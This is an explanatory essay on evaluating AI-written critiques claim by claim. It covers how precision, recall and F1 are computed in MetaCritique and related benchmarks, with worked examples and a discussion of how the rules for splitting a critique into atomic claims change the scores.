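# Scoring critiques claim by claim: precision and recall from atomic claims

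## What it means for a critique to have precision and recall

A critique is a written assessment of a piece of work that sets out what is wrong with it and sometimes what is right. Journal referees write critiques, and so do programmers who check a colleague's code. Language models now write them in large numbers, often about work that a language model produced. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to write critiques. In a typical example from their paper, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, a summary of a story's setting describes a medieval kingdom, and the one-sentence critique is that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game.

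The critiques in that study were meant to help the people who grade model output. Companies train chatbots partly on human ratings of their answers, and raters miss things. Raters who had a model's critiques found about 50% more faults in a summary. OpenAI later built CriticGPT, a model that critiques code, for the same purpose. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) reported in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* that it caught more planted bugs than the contractors OpenAI paid to review code.

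Critiques are also used in automatic grading. A generative reward model is a language model that compares two answers, writes a critique of them and then names the better one. Developers use its choices as the reward when they train another model. Critiques can also guide revision. The model in *CriticGen* (2026) scores an answer, diagnoses its weaknesses, writes a suggestion and rewrites the answer. Bad critiques do harm in all of these settings. A rater who believes a critique that reports a nonexistent bug marks down good code, and a model that revises in response to a false criticism may replace a correct sentence with a wrong one. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of methods that improve models through written feedback, ranks the quality of that feedback as the key factor in performance.

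### Why one overall grade is not enough

A single grade from a person or another model can hide a critique's specific strengths and faults, though it is the easiest measure to collect. McAleese and colleagues give the example of two critiques of the same faulty program. One correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim. The other contains two minor quibbles and no errors. A grader might reasonably give both a 4 out of 7 for opposite reasons, and nobody could recover those reasons from the grade alone. So the researchers asked their contractors separately whether each critique caught one particular bug, whether it left out any clear and severe problem, and whether it contained invented bugs or nitpicks. They also kept an overall rating.

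Checking the final verdict has a similar weakness. With two answers to choose from, random guessing gets the verdict right half the time, so a right verdict is weak evidence of a sound critique. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied generative reward models on pairs of answers for which people had already marked the better one and explained why. In one pair, about the causes of the French Revolution, the model picks the right answer because it has the better structure, and claims that both answers are factually correct. The human critic had found historical inaccuracies in the worse one. By their count, about 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts and about 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's came with flawed critiques. Another language model judged a critique flawed if it was too unlike the human one, so some of those critiques may have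 been sound but different.

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI peer reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The human reviewer whom the scientists rated best on each paper was correct in 92.3% of criticisms, and GPT-5.2 in 86.2%. Among the correct criticisms, GPT-5.2's were more significant, averaging 1.61 on a scale from 0 to 2, against 1.39 for the best human. A single score would let one difference offset the other, but a researcher deciding which comments to act on would rather know both.

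*The Critique of Critique* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a claim-by-claim method called MetaCritique, also tested the single grade directly. GPT-4 graded model-written critiques from 1 to 7, and the paper compared those grades with scores computed from human labels on every claim. The correlation was 0.39, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. This result should be discounted somewhat, because the human-based scores were themselves calculated claim by claim and an overall grade had no special reason to follow them. Still, 0.39 is low for two numbers that are supposed to measure the same thing.

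### Precision, recall and F1

The alternative is to count, using precision and recall, two measures from information retrieval, the study of search. Suppose a large library holds 20 books on beekeeping, and a search for "beekeeping" returns 10 books, 8 of which are about beekeeping. Precision is the share of the returned books that are about beekeeping, here 8 out of 10, or 0.8. Recall is the share of the library's beekeeping books that the search returned, here 8 out of 20, or 0.4. A search that returned only one correct book would have a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.05, while one that returned the whole library would have a recall of 1 but a precision close to 0.

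To calculate a critique's precision and recall, evaluators count atomic claims. An atomic claim is a single statement that a reader can judge by itself, though studies differ on where one claim ends and the next begins. Precision is the share of the critique's claims that are good, so invented faults lower it. Recall is measured against a reference critique, which is written by people or by a model and which the evaluator takes as the standard. It is the share of the reference critique's claims that the critique under test covers, so missed faults lower it. In *CodeReviewBench*, a benchmark for tools that review code automatically, Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) phrase the two measures as questions: "when this tool speaks, is it useful?" and "of the issues that mattered, how many did the tool catch?"

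It is easy to raise precision or recall by lowering the other. Zhang and colleagues observe that precision alone rewards silence and recall alone rewards verbosity. McAleese and colleagues saw this tradeoff throughout their work on CriticGPT: critiques that made more claims were likelier to catch a given bug, but also likelier to include a nitpick or an invented problem. Length can account for most of an apparent advantage. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), GPT's reviews of scientific papers raised a median of 36 concerns, compared with 11 for human reviewers, and covered more of the concerns in the pooled human reviews. After a correction for length, GPT was roughly level with the human baseline.

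For this reason most studies also report a combination, the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of its two inputs. For the beekeeping search, it is 2 × 0.8 × 0.4 / 1.2, or about 0.53, slightly below the ordinary average of 0.6. For the search that returned one correct book, the ordinary average is 0.53, but F1 is 0.10.

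### The Canberra example

Suppose someone asks a language model about the capital of Australia, and the model writes: "Canberra became Australia's capital in 1901. It lies on the coast. Sydney and Melbourne are smaller." All three sentences are wrong. The Australian colonies federated in 1901, but Parliament did not move to Canberra until 1927. The city is inland. Sydney and Melbourne are far larger.

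The reference critique has four claims:

- R1: the date is wrong.
- R2: Canberra is inland.
- R3: Sydney and Melbourne are larger.
- R4: the answer omits the reason for the choice of site.

The critique under test also has four, H1 to H4. (The H is for "hypothesis critique", the name Sun and colleagues use for a critique whose quality they are measuring.)

| Claim in the critique under test | True of the answer? | In the reference critique? |
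|---|---|---|
| H1: Canberra is not on the coast | Yes | Yes, it matches R2 |
| H2: the population figure is wrong | No, the answer gives none | No |
| H3: the writing is clear | Yes | No |
| H4: the answer does not mention Parliament House | Yes | No |

The critique under test covers only R2 out of R1 to R4, so its recall is 1/4. It doesn't mention the wrong date or the wrong sizes.

For precision there are two defensible counts, and the literature uses the one word for both. Truth-based precision is the share of a critique's claims that are true of the criticised work. H1, H3 and H4 are true, so it is 3/4. Match-based precision is the share of a critique's claims that also appear in the reference critique. Only H1 does, so it is 1/4. F1 inherits the difference:

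$$\frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.25}{0.75 + 0.25} = 0.375 \qquad\qquad \frac{2 \times 0.25 \times 0.25}{0.25 + 0.25} = 0.25$$

The same critique of the same answer correctly scores 0.375 or 0.25, depending on whether precision is truth-based or match-based. Truth-based precision rewards padding, since H3 and H4 are true but would not help anyone repair the answer. Match-based precision penalizes any claim that the reference lacks, even a useful one. Suppose H4 were instead the claim that the answer fails to mention Melbourne's years as the seat of government before 1927. That claim is true and arguably worth making, but match-based precision would stay at 1/4 because the reference does not include it.

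A shorter critique can have a higher F1 under either way of counting precision. A critique consisting of H1 alone would have a precision of 1 both ways and the same recall as the full critique, 1/4. Its F1 would be 0.4, which is higher than the full critique's. A long critique can also score higher if it covers enough of the reference. Twenty claims, ten of them false, that together covered R1 to R4 would have a recall of 1, a truth-based precision of 1/2 and an F1 of 0.67.

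### Which precision a study reports

The two counts differ greatly in practice. Sun and colleagues compute truth-based precision using a reference answer, meaning a correct answer to the original question. McAleese and colleagues also mean truth-based precision when they informally describe a more precise critic as one whose every claim is more likely to be true. Wang and colleagues check claims against a human critique, so their precision is match-based. *Beyond Rating* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI reviews of machine-learning papers, also uses match-based precision, defined as the share of an AI review's points that at least one human reviewer also made. Across the 15 systems tested, precision on weaknesses ranged from 0.19 to 0.31, with GPT-5.2 the lowest.

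GPT-5.2's precision of 0.19 measures something different from the share of its criticisms that are true. If it were that share, about four out of five of the criticisms would be false, but the scientists in the study by Kim and colleagues judged 86.2% of the model's criticisms correct. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the papers and instructions differed (Kim and colleagues allowed at most five criticisms per paper), but no plausible difference in papers could account for the gap.

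Kim and colleagues estimated that about 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms (plausibly 16% to 35%) had no counterpart in any human review of the same paper. Match-based precision would count all of these as errors. But the scientists found 81.8% of them correct, compared with 84.4% of the criticisms that did have a human counterpart, a difference that could easily be chance. The unmatched criticisms were somewhat less often highly significant. Matching a human review was therefore some indication that a criticism was important, but almost no indication that it was correct.

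Expert lists of faults have the same gaps in code review. Zhang and colleagues, some of whom work for makers of review tools, report that each fresh pass over the same 50 pull requests (proposed changes to a program) turned up real problems that the previous pass had missed. The expert list also entirely lacked 41 groups of concerns, each raised by at least three different tools. One response is to measure only recall. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) does this with errors planted in papers, because a comment on an untouched passage might be a false alarm or might point out a real flaw already in the paper, and telling these apart takes an expert.

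Two other uses of "precision" can mislead. In *CriticBench* (2024), precision is the share of the answers a model calls wrong that really are wrong, and the text of the critique does not affect it. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a method for training generative reward models, starts from a list of key points that a good critique should make. Its precision is the share of the key points addressed by the critique that the critique treats correctly. With R1 to R4 as the key points, the Canberra critique addresses one and gets it right, for a precision of 1 and an F1 of 0.4. H2, H3 and H4 do not affect either score, so the invented population figure goes unpenalized.

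### The steps from text to score

In the Canberra example a person can do the whole count by eye. For thousands of critiques a language model, the grading model, does most of the work, in this order:

1. The evaluator obtains a reference critique, and for truth-based precision usually a reference answer too, from people or from a model.
2. The grading model extracts the atomic claims from the critique under test and from the reference critique.
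3. It judges whether each claim in the critique under test is true of the criticised work.
4. It matches the claims of the two critiques against each other, to find which reference claims the critique under test covers.
5. The evaluator combines the counts into precision, recall and F1.

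## How MetaCritique scores a critique

MetaCritique uses GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for nearly all of these steps. GPT-4 writes the references, splits the critiques into claims and judges every claim. Only the final arithmetic happens outside the model. Any weakness in GPT-4's work therefore affects the score, and Sun and colleagues checked some parts of that work far more closely than others.

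GPT-4 receives five kinds of request:

| Request | What GPT-4 receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | The question | An answer that stands in for the correct one |
| Reference critique | The question and the criticised answer | A critique |
| Extraction | One critique | A list of atomic claims |
| Precision task | The question, the criticised answer, the reference answer and one claim from the critique under test | Written reasoning, then true or false |
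| Recall task | The critique under test and one claim from the reference critique | Written reasoning, then true or false |

The precision and recall tasks take one claim at a time, so longer critiques need more requests. In the paper's test set, a model-written critique yields about eight claims and a reference critique about seven. Scoring one critique therefore takes about 15 judgments, plus four requests for the references and the two extractions.

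### Writing the references

Reference answers and reference critiques are seldom available because they take so much work to write, so GPT-4 writes both. Sun and colleagues ask it for a reference critique with specific, actionable criticism and helpful suggestions. They don't ask for a complete list of faults, although recall treats the critique as one. GPT-4 also writes the reference critique without seeing the reference answer, so the two can contradict each other about whether the criticised answer is right.

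### Splitting critiques into units

Sun and colleagues call their atomic claims Atomic Information Units (AIUs). An AIU is the smallest piece of a critique that still conveys some information on its own. They think a score should reflect how much correct information a critique contains, and since information cannot be measured directly, they approximate it by counting AIUs. The prompts use the word "claims" instead to avoid confusing the model.

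GPT-4 extracts the claims from the critique alone. The prompt contains four worked examples and an instruction to list every claim worth checking, each as a short sentence that makes sense by itself. In one example, the critique is of an answer that recommends flour for sweetening bread, and one of the four claims listed is that sugar is sweet. Critics are unlikely to get that wrong, yet it counts as much toward the precision score as the criticism itself. Simple background facts can therefore inflate the score, as H3 and H4 did in the Canberra example.

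The examples are less clear about whether praise counts as a claim. In one, the critic says an answer is adequate apart from two problems, and the list of claims omits that remark. In the paper's main illustration, however, GPT-4 extracts and judges the claim that an answer is correct.

### Judging the units

In the precision task, GPT-4 decides whether one claim from the critique under test is true. It must treat the question as always correct, the reference answer as less reliable because GPT-4 wrote it and it may contain flaws, and the criticised answer as the least reliable. GPT-4 first works out what information it needs to check the claim, then reasons in writing and gives a verdict. A claim passes if it is a factual statement or if the relevant information states or implies it. Sun and colleagues expected the step-by-step reasoning to make the verdicts more reliable, and it also lets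 a person see why a claim failed.

GPT-4 must also judge claims about quality as true or false. In one worked example, the question is whether a dog sliding down a slope on a beach could be going uphill, and the claim is that the answer gives a clear and concise explanation. The correct verdict is false because the explanation never mentions which way the dog is moving.

In the recall task, GPT-4 sees the critique under test and one claim from the reference critique, but not the question or the answer. The reference claim counts as covered if the critique states it or a reader could deduce it from the critique. For instance, a critique that complains about missing details such as a victim's age covers the claim that a good summary should give the dead person's age. A request for a more concise answer does not cover a claim that the answer needs more detail.

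In the first version of the paper, Sun and colleagues write the scores out in full. If the critique under test has $m$ units $a^h_1, \dots, a^h_m$ and the reference critique has $n$ units $a^r_1, \dots, a^r_n$, then

$$s_p = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} I^p(a^h_i) \qquad s_r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I^r(a^r_i)$$

Here $I^p$ is 1 if the unit is factual and 0 otherwise, and $I^r$ is 1 if the critique under test covers the reference unit and 0 otherwise. Precision is $s_p$, recall is $s_r$, and F1 is their harmonic mean.

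The paper's main illustration shows how this works on a bad critique. The task is to fill the gap in a sentence with either Kevin or Nick: Kevin is more physically versatile than Nick because ___ is an injured athlete in bed. The right answer is Nick. A model chose Kevin, even though its own explanation described Nick as injured. Vicuna-33B, an open model, then wrote a critique that accepted the answer as correct but called the justification unclear.

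GPT-4 split this critique into seven units and judged five of them true:

- The answer is correct: false.
- The justification is unclear: true.
- The justification could be improved: true.
- The justification should focus on Kevin being versatile because he is uninjured: false.
- Kevin can perform various activities: true.
- Nick is injured and confined to bed: true.
- The explanation should be clearer and more concise: true.

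Precision is therefore 5/7. The reference critique had five units, including that the answer is wrong and that the right choice is Nick. GPT-4 judged two of the five covered, for a recall of 2/5. The F1 score is 20/39, or about 0.51. (The figure in the paper prints 10/39, which leaves out the factor of 2.)

That is a generous score for a critique that calls a wrong answer right, since anyone who relied on it would leave the answer unchanged. The wrong verdict counts as only one unit in seven, and true remarks about Kevin and Nick make up for it. Model-written critiques in the test set had an average F1 of 0.58 when people judged the units, so this one is only a little below average. One of the two recall credits is also doubtful. The reference unit is that the model should interpret the question's context correctly before answering, and Vicuna's critique contains nothing of the kind. Without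 that credit, F1 would fall to 0.31.

### The test set and its annotators

Sun and colleagues took 100 questions and flawed model answers from Shepherd, a 2023 dataset that pairs answers with critiques. The questions came from 16 public datasets and covered four tasks: question answering, reasoning, summarization and entailment (deciding whether one statement follows from another). The researchers left out tasks such as code generation, where finding errors takes special tools, so their results offer little guidance about critiques of code.

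Each answer had one human-written critique from Shepherd, two critiques by models and one reference critique by GPT-4. The researchers picked the two models at random from a pool of eight, which included GPT-3.5 and several open models but not GPT-4. Human critiques averaged 3.31 units, model critiques 8.10 and reference critiques 7.02, for a total of 2,653 units.

Two postgraduate students then did the precision and recall tasks in place of GPT-4, labelling each unit true or false without written reasons. A third postgraduate reviewed their labels and settled disagreements. The paper calls the resulting scores gold scores, and by these, 87.6% of the units in human critiques were true, against 71.9% in model critiques. Human critiques covered 48.7% of the reference units and model critiques 53.3%. F1 averaged over critiques was almost identical, at 58.24 for human critiques and 58.20 for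 model critiques (on a scale from 0 to 100), even though the share of true units differed by about 16 points.

### How often GPT-4 agreed with people

The researchers first compared GPT-4's verdicts with the gold labels one unit at a time. To see how well a person would do, they asked another postgraduate to label 100 randomly chosen units. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that agreed with the gold labels. The last row, calculated from the gold labels, gives the agreement a grader would get by always choosing the more common verdict.

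| Grader | Precision task, human critiques | Precision task, model critiques | Recall task, human critiques | Recall task, model critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postgraduate | 90.00 | 86.00 | 86.00 | 85.00 |
| GPT-4 | 89.12 | 87.96 | 85.47 | 86.82 |
| GPT-4, no prepared reference answer | 86.40 | 81.48 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.87 | 77.28 | 80.63 | 81.41 |
| Same verdict every time | 87.61 | 71.85 | 51.28 | 53.28 |

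GPT-4 did about as well as the postgraduate. With 100 units, chance alone could move the postgraduate's figures by six or seven points either way, which is enough to explain the small differences between the two.

GPT-4 beat a grader that gives every unit the same verdict by more than 30 points on the recall task and by 16 on the precision task for model critiques, but by only 1.5 on the precision task for human critiques. Human critics made so few false claims that marking every unit true would match the gold labels on 290 of 331 units, and GPT-4 matched them on 295. Its score of 89.12 on that task is the highest of its four results but the weakest evidence that it can tell a true criticism from a false one.

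The third row shows the value of a reference answer. When GPT-4 had to produce the reference answer and the verdict in a single step, its accuracy fell by about three points on human critiques and six on model critiques. Among the open models, a 70-billion-parameter version of WizardLM did best on the precision task, with 79.76 and 72.28, and a 13-billion-parameter version did best on the recall task, with 74.50 and 74.22. The smallest Llama 2 chat model scored only 8.55 and 5.98 on the recall task, so far below chance that it probably failed to give usable verdicts.

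### Correlation with the gold scores

The researchers also measured how closely MetaCritique's F1 scores followed the gold F1 scores across critiques. The Pearson correlation was 0.841 on human critiques and 0.886 on model critiques, compared with 0.508 and 0.390 for GPT-4's single overall grades. With the two WizardLM models replacing GPT-4 as judges, MetaCritique still reached 0.730 and 0.709.

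On human critiques, recall alone had a correlation of 0.844, as high as F1's, while precision alone had only 0.355. Sun and colleagues attribute precision's low correlation to people making few factual mistakes, which leaves little variation in their precision scores. On model critiques, precision reached 0.667 and recall 0.831, and F1 had a higher correlation than either.

The researchers also tested how well each method ranked pairs of model-written critiques. MetaCritique's F1 agreed with the gold F1 on which critique was better in 77% of pairs, while the overall grade agreed in only 33%. Ties may explain why the overall grade did worse than random picking, since two critiques can easily receive the same grade on a seven-point scale.

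The overall grade also depended on whether the critique was right about the answer's correctness. GPT-4 was told to give 4 to 7 if it was and 1 to 3 if it wasn't, so Vicuna's critique of the Kevin answer could get at most 3, even though its F1 was close to average. This helps explain the low correlation, and for the Kevin critique the overall grade is easier to defend than the F1.

### What the correlation leaves untested

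The annotators used GPT-4's reference answers, reference critiques and lists of units, and replaced GPT-4 only in judging whether each unit was true or false. The gold scores and the automatic scores therefore differ only in these verdicts. An error in the shared material moves both scores in the same way, and the correlation stays high.

Suppose that in the Canberra example the reference critique had missed the wrong date, R1. GPT-4 and the annotators would both measure recall over R2, R3 and R4, and give the critique under test 1/3. Another critique that pointed out only the wrong date would get a recall of 0 from both. The automatic and gold scores would agree perfectly, but both would be unfair to a critic who had found a real error. Extraction errors would also affect both scores. If GPT-4 split one criticism into five units, that criticism would count five times in each.

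This problem probably affects precision less, since an annotator who noticed a mistake in the reference answer could overrule it when labelling a claim. Recall has no such safeguard, because the reference critique determines which points a critique should make.

Sun and colleagues checked the shared material, but only with overall ratings. Two postgraduates, who could search online, rated it from 1 to 7. The reference answers averaged 6.51 and the reference critiques 6.56. Extraction averaged 6.72 for human critiques, 6.57 for model critiques and 6.79 for reference critiques. These high ratings make it unlikely that the references were often badly wrong.

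The human ratings are weaker evidence that the reference critiques were complete. A reference critique of a wrong answer earned a 7 if it clearly highlighted the most important errors and made very actionable suggestions, so it could omit lesser errors and still get full marks. The 1-to-7 scale was also nearly word for word the one GPT-4 used for its overall grades, so the reference critiques were checked with the kind of single grade that MetaCritique is meant to replace, though here people gave the grade. For extraction, the raters looked for missing, extra or redundant claims, but their scale did not cover how finely GPT-4 had divided the critique into claims.

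### Do better-scoring critiques lead to better answers?

One experiment checked the score against human preferences, which don't depend on GPT-4's references and units. For each of the 100 answers, GPT-4 wrote two revisions, each guided by a different model-written critique. People then compared the revisions without favouring length. The revision based on the critique with the higher MetaCritique F1 won 51% of the comparisons, tied 22% and lost 27%. Among the 78 comparisons with a winner, a split of 51 to 27 is unlikely to be luck, so the score gives some indication of which critique is more useful.

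The researchers tried six ways of choosing the better critique, including F1, precision alone, recall alone and GPT-4's overall grade. When people compared the resulting revisions, the methods won between 24% and 51% of the time, with F1 highest. When GPT-4 compared them, the range was only 40% to 48%. F1 still led, but these results give much less reason to prefer any one method. GPT-4 also wrote all the revisions, and a strong model may correct an answer regardless of the critique, so the experiment probably understates how much a bad critique would harm a weaker model's revisions.

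### The leaderboard

Sun and colleagues then scored five sources of critiques. AUTO-J, UltraCM and SelFee are open models with 13 billion parameters that can write critiques, and the human critiques come from Shepherd.

| Source of critiques | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUTO-J | 71.14 | 76.43 | 70.65 |
| GPT-3.5 | 68.72 | 80.79 | 64.27 |
| UltraCM | 67.79 | 73.64 | 66.77 |
| Human critics | 64.02 | 83.19 | 60.65 |
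| SelFee | 54.22 | 69.56 | 51.05 |

(The F1 column averages the F1 of each critique, so it is lower than the harmonic mean of the other two columns.)

The researchers concluded that open critique models have a problem with factual accuracy, since all three had a precision below 80 while GPT-3.5 and the human critics were above it. The precision scores support that conclusion, but the F1 ranking is harder to interpret. Human critics made the fewest false claims, yet they ranked fourth out of five because their recall was low. Recall measures how much of GPT-4's critique they reproduced, and they wrote less than half as many units as GPT-4. They had also written their critiques for another dataset, whereas GPT-3.5's critiques in the test set came from the same prompt that GPT-4 used for the reference critiques. A model trained to imitate GPT-4's critiques would have an advantage similar to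 GPT-3.5's.

The human row also gives reason to doubt the automatic verdicts. Shepherd's human critiques have a recall of 60.65 on the leaderboard, where GPT-4 judged the units, but 50.97 in the test set, where the annotators judged them. The paper does not specify whether both figures cover the same 100 critiques. If they do, recall was about ten points higher with GPT-4's verdicts than with the annotators'.

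Sun and colleagues acknowledge that recall is unsuitable for creative tasks, which may have many good answers. Two readers of the same poem can suggest entirely different improvements, both worthwhile. No reference critique could include every good suggestion, so a critic with an original and useful idea would get no credit for it.

### Use and revision since 2024

These figures describe GPT-4 as it was in 2024, and newer models may well judge units more accurately. Researchers have since reused and adapted MetaCritique's ideas, but no one seems to have published a repeat of its accuracy and correlation tests with a newer grading model.

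Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, used MetaCritique scores to analyse critiques written by several models. In their main experiment, they added a critique to each example used to train reward models, which predict how much people will like an answer. Critiques from larger models generally helped more. GPT-4 Turbo's critiques raised average accuracy by 0.16 and 0.14 for two untuned starting models, while critiques from a small Llama 2 model lowered it for the weaker of the two. This suggests that critique quality matters in practice, but it does not test whether MetaCritique measures that quality correctly, because the experiment compared critic models rather than high-scoring and low-scoring critiques.

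*Training Language Models to Critique With Multi-agent Feedback* (2024) also scores a critique unit by unit, but each unit is a flaw. The unit records the sentence at fault, a description, the criterion that the sentence violates, the severity and a suggested revision. GPT-4 is still the judge, but instead of marking each unit true or false as in MetaCritique, it sorts the unit into one of seven categories, each with its own severity score. A trivial flaw and a fatal one therefore no longer count the same, which would have helped with the Kevin critique.

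Wang and colleagues use human critiques as references, which avoids one of the main doubts about recall. They also put the whole calculation into one prompt, in which the grading model counts the claims and matches, computes precision, recall and F1, and reports them to four decimal places. This takes far fewer requests than MetaCritique, but any mistake the model makes in counting or arithmetic affects the score directly, whereas MetaCritique does the arithmetic in ordinary software.

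Some later work went back to judging critiques whole. *MM-CRITIC* (2025), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, has a grading model give each critique one score by comparing it with a reference critique whose score is fixed at 8. GPT-4 had no such reference when it gave its overall grades in 2024.

For *RealCritic* (2025), graduate students in science and engineering labelled critiques of mathematical solutions, using problems with known correct solutions and a list of specific failures to look for. One such failure is calling a correct solution wrong despite confirming every step. These labels do not depend on a model's standard for a good critique, so they avoid the circularity in MetaCritique's gold scores. However, they describe whole critiques and would need to be extended to single claims.

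The MetaCritique software accepts a user's own reference answer and reference critique, although its PyPI download page, *Evaluate the Quality of Critique*, still lists the same five sources of critiques and uses GPT-4 in its example. Anyone with expert-written critiques could run a better test of MetaCritique by scoring the same critiques against both kinds of reference and seeing how much the ranking changes.

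## What counts as one claim

Every precision and recall figure depends on a decision, made before any judging, about where one claim ends and the next begins. Sun and colleagues left most of that decision to GPT-4. Other researchers have written stricter rules, and the same criticism can count as one claim or five depending on the rules.

### Where the atomic unit comes from

Counting small units of content began with the evaluation of summaries. Two people who summarize the same article choose different words and often different points, so it is unfair to compare a machine's summary word by word with one human summary. For their Pyramid method, Nenkova and Passonneau (2004) instead broke several human summaries of the same texts into content units, each no longer than a clause. Each unit was weighted by the number of human summaries that expressed it, and a new summary scored well if it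 contained the heavily weighted units.

Fact-checkers use small units because a sentence about someone's life can give the right birthplace but the wrong birth year, and no single verdict on that sentence is fair. The FActScore method (Min et al., 2023) splits a generated biography into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information. The score is the share of those facts supported by a trusted source such as Wikipedia.

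MetaCritique's recall resembles the Pyramid method, and its truth-based precision resembles FActScore. Sun and colleagues compare their extraction step to two newer methods, one that extracts verifiable claims for fact-checking and another that extracts "atomic content units" from summaries. Unlike the Pyramid method, MetaCritique weights every unit equally, because with only one reference critique there is no way to tell which points several critics would have made.

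Critiques are harder to split into claims than summaries or biographies, which mostly report facts. A critique also judges, argues and advises, often within one sentence. For example, the sentence "The date in the first sentence is wrong, because Parliament sat in Melbourne until 1927, so change 1901 to 1927" contains a location, a fault, a reason and a fix. A grader can check the location and the fault against the criticised answer, but has to check the reason against the world. The fix is an instruction, so it can't be true or false as it stands. The parts also depend on each other, since the reason without the fault is only a fact about Australian history.

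### The definitions in use

Sun and colleagues define their unit by the information it carries, without mentioning faults, so a single objection can become several claims. In one of the examples they give GPT-4, a critic objects that an answer wrongly rejected sunlight as the oldest heat source on Earth. The example splits this objection into six claims. One is that the answer made a logical error, another is that sunlight is the right option, and the other four are facts about sunlight, such as that it comes to Earth.

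Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, defines a claim as one problem that needs one fix or one reply from the author. He wanted to know whether reviewers of the same paper raise the same problems, so he leaves out praise. A long bullet point becomes several claims only if its parts need different fixes. A cause and its consequence stay together, so "the assumption is too strong, so the bound is loose" is one claim.

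Kim and colleagues define a review item as one criticism of one aspect of a paper, which can run to several sentences. They separated the items by hand, following the reviewers' own bullet points, words such as "First" and "Second", and paragraph breaks. Human reviews had a median of 7 items, but one had 72. The AI reviewers wrote their items in a fixed format, with a main claim followed by quotations and comments as evidence.

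To evaluate finished critiques that compare two answers, Li and colleagues have GPT-5.5 extract every evaluative claim. These claims are separate from the key points they use in training. GPT-5.5 must split independent claims but keep a comparison on one criterion whole, so "A is more detailed than B" is one claim. It must also keep vague praise and every repetition, with no target number of claims. For a second measure, they reuse the prompt by Wang and colleagues, which counts only decisive reasons, meaning those strong enough to justify the choice between the two answers by themselves. If the human critique identifies a fatal error, only that error counts as a reference point.

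The Analytical Critique Unit in *Training Language Models to Critique With Multi-agent Feedback* puts one flaw and its suggested revision in a single record. The critic models write their critiques in this form, so no one has to extract claims afterwards.

*Peerify* (2026), a benchmark for checking the claims in peer reviews, compared three claim extractors, including one that parses the grammar of each sentence. The best overall was Qwen3-4B, a small language model instructed to write atomic claims that make sense out of context. It struck the best balance between keeping claims small, independent of context and faithful to the review.

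### One criticism under five rules

Suppose a critic of the Canberra answer writes, "The first sentence gives the wrong year. Australia became a federation in 1901, but Parliament sat in Melbourne and Canberra did not exist yet. The answer should say that Canberra became the capital in 1937." The critic identifies a real error and gives sound reasons, but the proposed correction is wrong because Parliament moved to Canberra in 1927.

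| Rule | Resulting claims | True | Truth-based precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | The year is wrong; Australia federated in 1901; Parliament sat in Melbourne; Canberra did not exist yet; the right year is 1937 | 4 of 5 | 0.80 |
| Li and colleagues | The year is wrong, for the reasons given; the right year is 1937 | 1 of 2 | 0.50 |
| Gusev | The answer gives the wrong year | 1 of 1 | 1.00 |
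| Kim and colleagues | The whole passage, judged by its main point | 1 of 1 | 1.00 |
| Analytical Critique Unit, if every part must be right | The whole passage as one record | 0 of 1 | 0.00 |

These cuts were made by hand from the written rules. A model with the same instructions might cut differently, particularly under the rule by Li and colleagues, which requires deciding whether a historical fact is an "evaluative" claim. Gusev never calculates truth-based precision, and the last row is stricter than the method it comes from, which has no true-or-false verdict. Still, the scores for this one short paragraph cover the whole scale, from 0 to 1.

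The fairest score depends on what the critique is for. For a reader who wants to know where the answer is wrong, the critique works well and 1.00 is reasonable. But a model that followed the critique exactly when revising the answer would replace one wrong year with another, so even 0.80 is too high for that use.

How a critique is split into claims also decides how much the criticism weighs against the rest of it. Suppose the critic adds a false criticism, "The population figure is wrong," when the answer gives no population figure. Precision is now 4/6, or 0.67, under the rule by Sun and colleagues, and 1/2 under Gusev's. Without the sentence about federation, Parliament and Canberra, precision would be only 1/3 under the rule by Sun and colleagues, but still 1/2 under Gusev's. That sentence doubles the score under the first rule because it adds three true facts about Australian history,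 though none of them is a criticism.

In general, if criticism $i$ yields $k_i$ claims, of which a share $p_i$ is true, then

$$P = \sum_i \frac{k_i}{K}\, p_i \qquad\text{where } K = \sum_i k_i$$

Precision is an average over the criticisms, weighted by the number of pieces into which the grading model cut each one. Cutting every criticism into twice as many pieces, with the same share of them true, therefore leaves $P$ unchanged. But critics explain some points at length and state others in five words, so an information-based unit gives more weight to the points they explain at length. Recall has the same problem, except that its weights depend on how much the writer of the reference critique explained each point.

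### Praise and overall verdicts

Gusev excludes praise, and an Analytical Critique Unit can only record a flaw, but Li and colleagues include praise. *ReviewMap* (2026), a scheme for sorting peer-review comments by their function, puts praise and criticism in one category, assessment. A reviewer who writes that an analysis clearly shows what each component contributes is assessing the paper, as is one who complains that a reported latency leaves out preprocessing time.

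Leaving praise out can hide a critic's worst mistake. In the Kevin and Nick example, Vicuna's critique called a wrong answer correct. Gusev's rule would exclude that remark as praise and leave only the complaint that the justification is unclear, which GPT-4 judged true. The critique's truth-based precision would rise from 5/7 to 1. Keeping praise can also inflate precision, because compliments are easy to get right. The Canberra critique's remark that the writing is clear (H3) raises its truth-based precision from 2/3 to 3/4.

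Praise should count as a claim only if it can be checked and could be wrong in a way that matters, as with "the date is correct" or "the proof is valid". Counting praise and fault-finding separately would be better still, so that a critic can't make up for an invented fault with a compliment.

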